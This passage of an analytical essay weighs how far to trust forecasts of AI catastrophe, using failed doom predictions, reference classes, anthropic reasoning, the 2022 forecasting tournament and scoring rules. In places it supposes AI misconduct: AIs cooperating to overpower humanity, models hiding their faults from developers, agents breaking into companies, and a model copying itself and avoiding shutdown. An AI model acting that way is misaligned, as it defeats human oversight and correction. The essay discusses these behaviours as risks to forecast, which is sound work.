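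Whether there will be a single decisive moment also depends on how many AIs it would take to overpower humanity. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent any one AI from becoming strong enough to do it alone, and ought to try. But stopping a superintelligent hacker may require a superintelligent security system, and a world that relies on many such AIs to restrain each other is in danger if they cooperate. Limiting how they communicate might help, though he expects this to be difficult with very capable AIs. AIs could also overpower humanity by grabbing power separately. He thinks this is easier to prevent when the attempts are spread over a long period, because people have more time to notice and correct each one. Barnett's comparison looks weaker if AIs can cooperate, because Microsoft needs thousands of employees who would refuse to help it conquer the world, whereas an AI might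 need only copies of itself.

If AI becomes more capable gradually, people have more chances to correct it, but only if its faults are visible. Suppose the first in a series of models has a 40% chance of containing a fault that would eventually be fatal, and developers halve that chance for the next model each time they study a failure. After they have studied five failures, the risk falls to 1.25%. If the models learn to hide their faults after the second failure, the risk stays at 10%, however many more models the developers test.

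## What failed predictions of doom show

Many sceptics distrust the AI-risk pessimists for a simpler reason, which requires no opinion about whether developers will get a second try. People have predicted the end of the world before, and the world is still here. The argument has three steps:

1. People have predicted many catastrophes that never came.
2. The prediction of an AI catastrophe resembles those predictions.
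3. It is therefore probably false too.

Nobody disputes the first step. The other two depend on what counts as a resemblance and on why the earlier catastrophes never came.

### A century of expected apocalypses

Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, makes the best current case in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026). He finds almost no popular fear before 1914 that technology would destroy civilisation. Some Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. After the First World War, nearly every Western thinker began to fear that the next war would destroy civilisation. Since then people have expected the end to come from nuclear explosions, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, the exhaustion of metals and fuels, pollution and global warming. The public gradually loses interest in each predicted apocalypse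 when it hasn't happened after twenty or thirty years.

Landau-Taylor thinks all these scares grew in much the same way. Intellectuals describe something that would end civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right that it would. Running out of coal in the 1860s, for example, would have stopped industry. Some then give a vivid account of it happening within a decade or two, based on much weaker arguments. The careful ones add caveats, which journalists and novelists drop. He sees the same leap from "possible in principle" to "happening soon" in the case for AI catastrophe, and thinks the graphs of when powerful AI will arrive add nothing to the experts' feeling that it will be soon.

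This argument is more useful than a list of old scares because it identifies the step where the forecasts went wrong. A reader can ask any pessimist what evidence supports the timing. It works less well against Yudkowsky, who refuses to give dates and whose main claim is about what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence. Landau-Taylor also looked only for scares that came to nothing, not for warnings that started the same way and came true, so he can't say how often the pattern leads to a false alarm. He does say that readers should judge each prediction on its technical merits, and that technology's power to destroy keeps growing.

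Some of the failed predictions Landau-Taylor cites were also close to being right. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mostly through air attack. The war came seven years later, bombers burned whole cities, and by Landau-Taylor's figure about 7% of Europe's people died. He points out that the Thirty Years' War killed a similar share with pikes and muskets. Baldwin was wrong that civilisation would be wiped out, but someone who had dismissed his warning and expected a peaceful decade would have been much more wrong.

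Andrew Ng used a lighter version of the argument in *Existential Risk?* (2023). He agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that a moral panic greets each new technology, and recommended the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old panics. People once feared that lifts would cause brain fever, that recorded sound would harm babies and that the car, or "devil wagon", was out to destroy the world. Most of these fears are about health and morals, and a collection of silly fears would leave out warnings that proved right, such as those about cigarettes. Ng himself noticed that the fear of AI was different because scientists he respected, including Hinton, shared it. He promised to keep an open mind and to ask some of them how extinction would happen.

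### Ehrlich's famines and Simon's metals

Sceptics' favourite example of a failed forecaster is Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who died in March 2026. His book *The Population Bomb* (1968) opens, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) reports that the death rate instead fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, while the population grew from 3.5 billion to 8.3 billion.

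The Los Angeles Times' *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) reports that Ehrlich also said in 1971 that he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. Though this sounds sillier than the famine forecast, it is a smaller failure in one respect, because half of all even-money forecasts should fail. He allowed no chance of being wrong about the famines, which he said nothing could prevent. The column also mocks the New York Times for calling his predictions "premature" in its obituary. The mockery is fair, because Ehrlich gave dates, and if a forecast can still be called premature nearly sixty years later, nothing could show it to be wrong.

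Paul Ehrlich's warnings seemed at least plausible at the time, according to Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms*, and older scientists had said similar things. He was right that the population would keep growing fast, but he wrongly assumed that farmers couldn't keep up. They raised the calories available per person by more than a third. An AI-risk pessimist could make the same mistake by assuming that AI will improve quickly while the methods for controlling it won't improve at all. The false alarm also did harm. The Los Angeles Times column cites a report that population programmes sterilised millions of people, often by coercion, in countries including Mexico, Peru and Bangladesh. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objects that a scientific journal's tribute called Ehrlich a "visionary" without mentioning that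 he wanted to press India into compulsory sterilisation.

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would overcome shortages, offered Ehrlich a bet on the price of any raw materials he chose. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the $1,000 basket cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. The inflation-adjusted price fell, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

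The real price of the metals fell by about 36%, based on figures in Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021). The basket cost $1,003.93 in 1990, but it would have had to cost about $1,574 to keep pace with the 57.4% rise in general prices. People often misread the cheque as a fall of more than half, as Reason does.

Simon may have been lucky in his decade. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the 99 periods overlap heavily and the data contain only about eleven separate decades. The result also depends on how prices are measured. HumanProgress' *Luck or insight* measured them by the hours a worker would have to work to pay them, and found that Simon would have won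 54.2% of the time.

In *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (Our World in Data, 2025), Ritchie thinks the bet was a poor test of either man's view, since both views were about the long run and metal prices fluctuate from year to year. She still sides with Simon, because the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900, and 250 times as much nickel, at prices that have barely changed.

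Ehrlich said the bet meant nothing. In a column by Meadows, he compares Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says things are going well as he passes the tenth floor. The joke describes a real mistake, but Ehrlich could have told it whatever the prices had done, and he had picked the metals himself. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet on other measures of the state of the world, which Simon refused. According to *Care to Wager Again?*, by Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak, Ehrlich and Schneider would have been ahead after ten years on the measures that anyone could check. So the bet is weak evidence about which man understood the world better, and the famine forecast counts much more heavily against Ehrlich.

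### The year 2000 problem

Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s stored years as two digits to save expensive computer memory. They expected their programs to be replaced long before 2000, but many never were. A program that took "00" to mean 1900 could miscalculate a pension or stop working. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), a special committee of the US Senate called the problem a "worldwide collective crisis". Some Americans expected society to break down and stocked up on tinned food.

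The senators themselves expected much less. According to Internet Scout, a guide to websites, they forecast in their report "a bump in the road" for Americans, with no major or lasting breakdown of essential services. They worried more about health care, which was behind on its repairs, and about Russian nuclear power and missile systems.

By the usual estimates, organisations around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing the faults, and 1 January 2000 passed quietly. The committee subtitled its final report "Crisis Averted". Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* quotes the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, as saying that the press underreported trouble abroad because many people were too embarrassed to talk about it.

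A quiet New Year can't show whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was always small. Suppose a quiet day had an 80% chance of happening if the danger was serious and the repairs were good, and a 95% chance if the danger was small. A quiet day would then multiply the odds that the danger was small by only about 1.2.

The results for people who did few repairs are more informative. Critics pointed out that countries such as Italy had started late and still had little trouble. Suppose such a country had a 30% chance of little trouble if the danger was serious, and a 90% chance if it was small. Seeing little trouble there would then triple the odds that the danger was small. Defenders of the repairs answered that these countries depended less on old computers and bought much of their software from suppliers who had already fixed it. If that raises the 30% chance to 60%, the odds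 go up by only half. The best evidence probably comes from the repairers' own tests, in which they set a computer's clock forward to 2000 and could see what would have failed.

The faults were real, but the forecasts of collapse were probably exaggerated. The episode therefore counts as a failed prediction for the people who stockpiled tinned food, but not for the senators, who were roughly right.

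A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster will look false afterwards, as happened to some extent here and might have happened with the ozone layer if nobody had measured the hole. A long list of failed predictions is therefore weaker evidence against forecasters than it seems, but any forecaster whose prediction fails can also claim that the warning saved everyone. A fair test is whether people did what the forecaster said was necessary. Ehrlich fails it, since he had said the famines would come in spite of any crash programme. If AI has killed nobody by 2036, Hubinger will be able to make this claim only if developers have found and corrected faults that would have been dangerous. It would help if developers kept good records of such faults, so that others could check.

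### The coffeepocalypse

In 2024, Scott Alexander responded on Astral Codex Ten to the claim that AI would be safe because people had once worried about coffee, which he called the "coffeepocalypse" argument. He wrote that one false alarm shows only that false alarms happen, which everybody already knew. He compared the argument to saying that AI must be a fish because a foolish person once denied that halibut were fish.

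He considered whether the coffee story might remind people of a general rule, that worries about new things usually come to nothing. To establish the rule, he said, someone would have to show that false panics are more common than dangers people ignored, and he could easily name dangers of that kind, including tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. He also explained why one more example should hardly move anyone. A person who goes looking for false alarms is bound to find some. He noticed that his own side does the same thing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms less than a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. That story doesn't show that superintelligence is possible either. (Alexander added that the coffee panic wasn't even silly. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed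 revolutions, and some did.)

Alexander's reply answers the single anecdote. It is weaker against Landau-Taylor's version, which covers a century of scares and offers a reason why they went wrong. Most of Alexander's examples of ignored dangers, such as leaded petrol, also differ from AI because hardly anyone predicted they would end the world, which helps the sceptics' case. He says that plenty of predictions of mass death have come true, and the Second World War is a good example, but no prediction of the end of civilisation has.

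Some researchers have tried to do the counting Alexander asked for, at least for hazards to health and the environment. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is a pair of reports on hazards such as lead in petrol. The first examined 14 cases, and edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* notes that in some of them governments ignored even "loud and late" warnings. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the second report, says that most of the cases in the two reports were early warnings that nobody acted on. Hansen and Tickner also reviewed 88 alleged false alarms, building on *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). They counted only four in which regulators had clearly acted against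 a danger that didn't exist. Many of the rest were real risks, or risks that scientists were still debating.

These are good reasons not to assume that a warning is false because it is alarming. But the agency looked for warnings that had been ignored, just as the Pessimists Archive looked for silly ones. A regulator's false alarm about a sweetener also has little in common with a forecast of extinction.

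A long record of false alarms, like bias in the forecaster, can make the next warning worthless as evidence. But however long the record is, it can't by itself make the danger less likely. To conclude that an AI catastrophe is improbable, a sceptic also needs to show that the base rate is low.

### Choosing what to count

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating a rate from a small number of cases. If something has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the chance that it happens in the next one is:

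(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Suppose fifty predictions of doom have all failed. The chance that the next one comes true is then 1 in 52, or about 2%.

The rule assumes that, before the first case, every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. With no cases it gives 50%, and few people would put the chance that high for the first prophecy of doom they heard. Someone who already thought that such prophecies came true once in a thousand times would hardly change that estimate after fifty failures. The rule also treats the fifty as separate tests, though Ehrlich alone could account for half a dozen. If the fifty came from only five scares, the rule would give 1 in 7, or 14%.

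The bigger difficulty is choosing a reference class, the set of past cases to count, because an AI catastrophe belongs to many sets at once. Of the counts below, only the eight scares come from a source, Landau-Taylor's list of popular scares, excluding AI. The other counts are invented.

| Reference class | Cases | Came true | Estimate by Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prophecies of the end of the world, including religious ones | 500 | 0 | 0.2% |
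| Popular scares that technology would destroy civilisation | 8 | 0 | 10% |
| Warnings by a technology's own builders that it might do so | 4 | 0 | 17% |
| A more capable group meets a weaker one, which loses most of its people or its land | 10 | 6 | 58% |

Landau-Taylor's own list leads to Hubinger's figure of 10% only by coincidence. Almost all of that 10% comes from the rule's starting assumption, because eight cases are too few to outweigh it. Two or three of the eight also aren't over yet, since nuclear weapons still exist and the planet is still warming.

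Sceptics tend to use the first two classes, and they have a point, because the people in those classes also felt sure and many had impressive arguments. But a preacher who calculates the date of the Last Judgment from scripture and an engineer who has watched an AI agent break into a company reach the same conclusion and have almost nothing else in common.

Warnings from the people who build a technology seem more relevant. They know it better than anyone, and most have a reason to play down its dangers. Manhattan Project scientists helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which in 1947 set its Doomsday Clock at seven minutes to midnight. However, builders' knowledge of a technology may not extend to its effects on the world. In 1950 Szilard warned of cobalt bombs that could cover the Earth in lasting fallout, but Landau-Taylor says the weather would spread the fallout far too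 unevenly to do that. Marcus makes much the same complaint about AI insiders.

Pessimists prefer the last class because it concerns what happens to people rather than who predicted it. The population of the Americas collapsed after Europeans arrived in 1492, though disease caused much of the collapse. Japan, however, kept its independence after American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s. Sceptics can fairly reply that people build and train AI systems and decide when to switch them on, whereas the Aztecs had no such control over the Spaniards. They can add that people remember the encounters that went worst.

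No reference class is inherently correct. The best ones share with AI the features that would cause or prevent a catastrophe, and forecasters should choose them before they know the rate. Kunda's experiments suggest that people who try several classes will tend to keep the one whose answer they like best. If reasonable classes give rates from 0.2% to 58%, history provides only a very rough starting point.

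### Extinctions leave nobody to count them

Every prediction of human extinction must have failed so far, or nobody would be here to list the failures. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) explains how this could mislead people who use the past to estimate risks.

"Anthropic Shadow: Observation Selection Effects and Human Extinction Risks" uses the example of a giant volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a certain period and that humanity would have only a 10% chance of surviving. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive on 50 of the 500 that had one. If the survivors on those 550 planets studied their geology, they would find an eruption on only 50 of them, or 9%. Survivors who took 9% as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as the chance of survival falls, and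 if nobody could survive an eruption, no survivors would find one in their planet's past, however likely it had been.

Ćirković and his colleagues were writing mainly about natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. They think the eruption of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago may have reduced humanity to about a thousand people. The remedy they describe is to use evidence that doesn't depend on our survival. For example, astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, because those explosions wouldn't have killed us.

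Later critics, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas, have argued that survival doesn't bias the estimate if people reason about it properly. In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and they all miss. He could never have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they hadn't been trying to hit him. In the same way, if one theory gave humanity a 50% chance of surviving until now and another gave it 99%, our survival would roughly double the odds in favour of the second. Defenders of the anthropic shadow would treat our survival as given and leave the odds unchanged. Philosophers haven't settled which approach is right.

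The answer matters little for AI. Under any theory, no AI could have killed everyone until recently, so humanity's survival up to now is almost no evidence for or against the danger. The answer matters more for old predictions of extinction by nuclear war. It is irrelevant to Ehrlich's forecast, because a famine that killed hundreds of millions would have left billions of people to record it.

### Starting from two per cent

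Suppose someone accepts the 2% anyway, as a compromise between the classes. Those odds, 1 to 51, are only a starting point, because they leave out all evidence specific to AI. Evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 5.7 would raise the probability to Hubinger's 10%, and a ratio of 969 would raise it to Yudkowsky's 95%.

A sceptic who stops at 2% ignores the break-ins of 2026 and every argument about how training shapes goals. Pessimists also make a mistake if they ignore the 2%, because people have been confidently wrong about the end of the world before. The sceptic's mistake may be smaller than it looks if the evidence about AI is weak or mixed, since evidence that training gives models ordinary human concepts would lower the odds again. But even 2% is hardly reassuring. Few people would board an aircraft with a one-in-fifty chance of crashing, even if the passenger who warned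 them had been wrong about the last fifty flights.

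## How forecasts of extreme outcomes are made and scored

History gives only a rough starting point for the probability of an AI catastrophe, so most published figures come from asking people for their estimates. The quickest way is a survey, but small changes in wording can change the answers a great deal. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about occupations instead, the date was 2116, 69 years later. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first.

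From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute sought more careful answers by running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people argued about threats to humanity. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions such as who will win a foreign election.

### The tournament of 2022

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that his team spent about six months writing definitions for the tournament, because earlier forecasts of harm from AI had covered everything from annoyance to extinction. They defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

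Participants first made their forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage the institute combined the two kinds of team, and in the last each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them, and they wrote more than five million words. The institute set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for participants whose short-term forecasts proved accurate. It also paid for persuasive arguments.

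The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimates for all causes combined, and Karger gave the figures for individual causes in the interview.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
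| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | almost the same |

Both groups were much less pessimistic than the best-known pessimists. Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" for a single decade is over three times the AI experts' estimate for the rest of the century, and about 26 times the superforecasters' estimate.

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, and some blamed the format. One had often changed other people's minds in conversation, and had changed their own, but could not remember either ever happening in a written comment thread. Another never got to know their team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

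The experts were also an unusual group. They had volunteered for a project that lasted months, and Karger calls them a convenience sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to drop out (51% compared with 19%). *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of research against the danger of engineered diseases, still treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating that danger, while warning that its forecasts may be wrong. Both the label and the warning are fair. The tournament's figures are the best in a field where the alternatives are mostly surveys and individual guesses.

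The tournament also produced some evidence about temperament. People who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for diseases and nuclear war too, as they would if they were gloomy. Karger thinks they may instead believe that the world is fragile, or that AI will make the other dangers worse, and he says the data can't separate these explanations. But the experts agreed with the superforecasters about asteroids and other natural causes, for which there is a usable base rate. If the experts exaggerated every danger, their estimates for natural causes should have been higher than the superforecasters' too.

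Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants who were most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried other people would be. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon.

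This is some of the best evidence for the bias charge, because it comes from the forecasts themselves. But a worried person who reasoned well might also produce the first half of the pattern. Coxon and Hubinger both say that the danger will come from later models, not current ones, so their forecasts should become more extreme the further ahead they look. Overestimating how many people share a worry is harder to defend, but it is a mistake about other people, not about AI. The sceptics' forecasts won't be tested before 2100 either.

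### How accurate the forecasters were

By the middle of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups. On four questions about AI, both groups had expected much slower progress than occurred.

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
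|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results all depend on how fast language models improved, so it is safer to treat them as one large surprise, which favours the experts by perhaps 2 or 3 to 1. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

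Over all 38 questions the experts had no such advantage. Both groups overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would become and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts made larger errors on both. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to rule out chance. Both groups did far better than the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison sample of educated members of the public. But the individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. This record should worry anyone who wants to use the same people to forecast an unprecedented event.

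The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their long-term forecasts. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried about 2100 than the least accurate quarter.

Sceptics therefore can't cite the superforecasters' general record as proof that 0.38% is about right, nor can pessimists cite the AI surprises as proof that 3% is. Still, a mixture of 38 questions about hydrogen, weapons and mathematics is a crude test of who understands AI. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

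### What the two sides disagreed about

In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the smaller project, in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics hardly changed each other's forecasts. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The institute reports that participants worked for eight weeks, the sceptics for a median of 80 hours and the worried group for 31, and that by the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to explain why the worried group still put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%.

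Both groups thought AI would probably become powerful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work. They disagreed about what would follow, and how soon. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, the worried group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450.

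The two sides almost agreed in their forecasts for the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a wider set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. These figures can't be compared directly with those for 2100, because both the outcomes and the period differ. But they make it hard to say that the sceptics think AI is harmless, and many of the sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high.

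The two groups based their dates on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Each side had in effect chosen a reference class, and eight weeks of discussion did not persuade either to abandon it.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

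The break-ins of 2026 meet part of that description, since an agent that enters a company's computers has acquired resources. They don't show that a model could also copy itself and resist shutdown for long. But the sceptics said in advance what evidence would change their minds, as a fair test of stubbornness requires, so it would be worth asking the same 11 people for their estimates again.

If the sceptics' figure for 2100 is low mainly because they expect slow change, evidence that AI is improving faster than superforecasters expected should raise it, even if they learn nothing new from it about how AI systems behave. How much it should rise depends on whether success at mathematics means that what they expect around 2450 will come sooner. A sceptic could reasonably reply that winning mathematics medals is very different from running the world.

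### Ten safe years

Waiting to see what happens would settle little. Three forecasters might give AI a 1%, a 10% and a 99% chance of killing everyone within ten years. If the ten years pass safely, the first gave that outcome a probability of 99%, the second 90% and the third 1%. The safe decade favours the first forecaster over the second by only 1.1 to 1 (99 to 90), but over the third by 99 to 1.

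Surviving past the predicted date can refute a forecast of near-certain catastrophe, but a safe decade barely distinguishes Hubinger's forecast from a sceptic's. If the 10% and 1% forecasters repeated their figures every decade, it would take more than 300 years of safety to favour the 1% forecaster by 20 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the 10% forecaster by 10 to 1, but nobody would be left to record it. A safe decade without a superintelligence would not count against Yudkowsky's claim, which has no date and applies only if one is built.

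Bets have the same problem, because a pessimist can't collect winnings after the world ends. In 2017 Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky solved this by having the optimist pay first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. This amounts to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone with no fear of AI might accept those terms just to borrow the money, so the bet is weak evidence of how confident Yudkowsky was.

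When a forecaster answers many questions, researchers can add up a score. A scoring rule is "proper" if people get the best score, on average, by giving their real opinion. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, compare two proper rules. If *f* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, then:

Brier score = 2 × (1 − *f*)², where 0 is best and 2 is worst

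logarithmic score = ln(*f*), where 0 is best and there is no worst

| Probability given to an event | Brier score if it doesn't happen | Brier score if it does | Logarithmic score if it doesn't happen | Logarithmic score if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | almost 0 | 2.00 | −0.0001 | −9.2 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 1.96 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 1.62 | −0.11 | −2.3 |
| 99% | 1.96 | 0.0002 | −4.6 | −0.01 |

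If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it one chance in a hundred and one who gave it one in ten thousand get almost the same Brier score. The logarithmic rule penalises the second forecaster twice as heavily as the first, and it gives anyone who called the disaster impossible a score of minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset. Karger and his co-authors prefer the logarithmic rule for extreme risks for that reason. A forecaster who was certain of a disaster that doesn't happen also scores minus infinity.

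Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want forecasters to give honest probabilities and leave policymakers to weigh the stakes. They oppose scoring rules that penalize missing a catastrophe more than raising a false alarm, which some people favor because a missed catastrophe does so much more harm. They argue that forecasters would score best under such a rule by exaggerating the risk, and readers couldn't tell how much of a forecast was opinion and how much was caution.

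### Scores that don't wait for 2100

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 today, so researchers look for substitutes. One is a set of intermediate predictions, which Karger and his co-authors call early-warning indicators. In a good set, each event is closely connected with the distant outcome but not with the other events, so each adds new information. The four AI questions in the tournament are too closely connected with each other. The METR question is more closely connected with the distant outcome than they are, since both sides agreed that a positive finding would be alarming.

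Forecasters can also predict each other. In reciprocal scoring, the organisers divide accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team tries to guess the other's median forecast. The teams get their scores within days, even if the question is about 2100. If a team can't communicate with its rivals and believes they are sensible and well informed, its best strategy is to work out the true answer and assume they will too.

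Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an experiment that tested this method on 1,500 members of the public. A third of them simply gave their opinions on short-term questions. Another third could earn money by being accurate, and the rest could earn it by predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid one.

In the tournament, the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every cause. This is limited evidence for the lower figures. The experiment used questions that were resolved soon, and people had good reason to think superforecasters would get them right. Nobody knows whether superforecasters are right about extinction. If everyone in a group said 1% when the evidence justified 10%, a person who predicted that the group would say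 1% would get a perfect score. Superforecasters are also a small community and have discussed forecasts together for years, which makes it easier for them to guess each other's views.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A forecaster who relies on an argument should also allow for the possibility that it contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to do this when some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Physicists had calculated that the risk was tiny. But a calculation gives only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

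P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

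Experts also probably make mistakes more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, although they know lives depend on it.

The same formula lowers estimates that are very high, as the paper points out. Suppose an argument implies a 99% chance of AI catastrophe. A reader gives it an even chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 5% if it were not:

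0.99 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.52

The reader should say 52%. To reach 95%, they would have to be about 96% sure that the argument was sound, which is a lot of confidence to have in an argument about machines that nobody has built. The same correction applies to confident sceptics. If someone is 90% sure of an argument that the risk is 0.1%, and would otherwise say 5%, they should report about 0.6%, six times the argument's figure. Estimates in the middle change much less, because the argument's figure is close to what the person would say without it.

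Ord and colleagues suggest judging how far to trust an argument by dividing it into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. A pessimist's theory might be that training gives AI systems goals that nobody intended, and the model might describe how a particular company's system would act on those goals. If a reader thinks the theory has a 75% chance of being adequate, the model a 70% chance if the theory is adequate, and the calculations a 98% chance of being correct, multiplying the three gives the whole argument about a 51% chance of being sound.

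Additional arguments raise the estimate if they would not fail for the same reason. If two independent arguments each support a forecast of 99%, and each has a 50% chance of being sound, there is a 75% chance that at least one is sound. The estimate then rises from 52% with one argument to about 76% with two. Two versions of the comparison with evolution would not have this effect, because the same mistake could invalidate both.

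Yudkowsky might answer that he has already allowed for being wrong, and that his figure would otherwise be even closer to 100%. If so, applying the formula to it would count the same doubt twice. But then he needs to say how likely he thinks his argument is to fail, and how likely he thinks catastrophe would be if it did. Readers could check whether those two numbers are reasonable, which they can't do with the 95% alone.

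### The most extreme of many estimates

The highest estimate in a group is probably too high, even if nobody in the group is biased. In a hypothetical case, 20 forecasters have the same evidence, which justifies a probability of 10%. Each makes an honest error, typically by a factor of about three in the odds, and is as likely to err upwards as downwards. The highest of the 20 estimates will then usually be near 46% and the lowest near 1.4%. With 100 forecasters and the same evidence, the extremes will usually be about 64% and 0.7%.

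A journalist looking for a striking figure, or a television producer looking for a frightened scientist, will tend to pick a mistaken estimate. Statisticians call a version of this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. The usual remedy is to move extreme estimates towards the middle of the group. On the tournament's resolved questions, the median forecast of all participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's.

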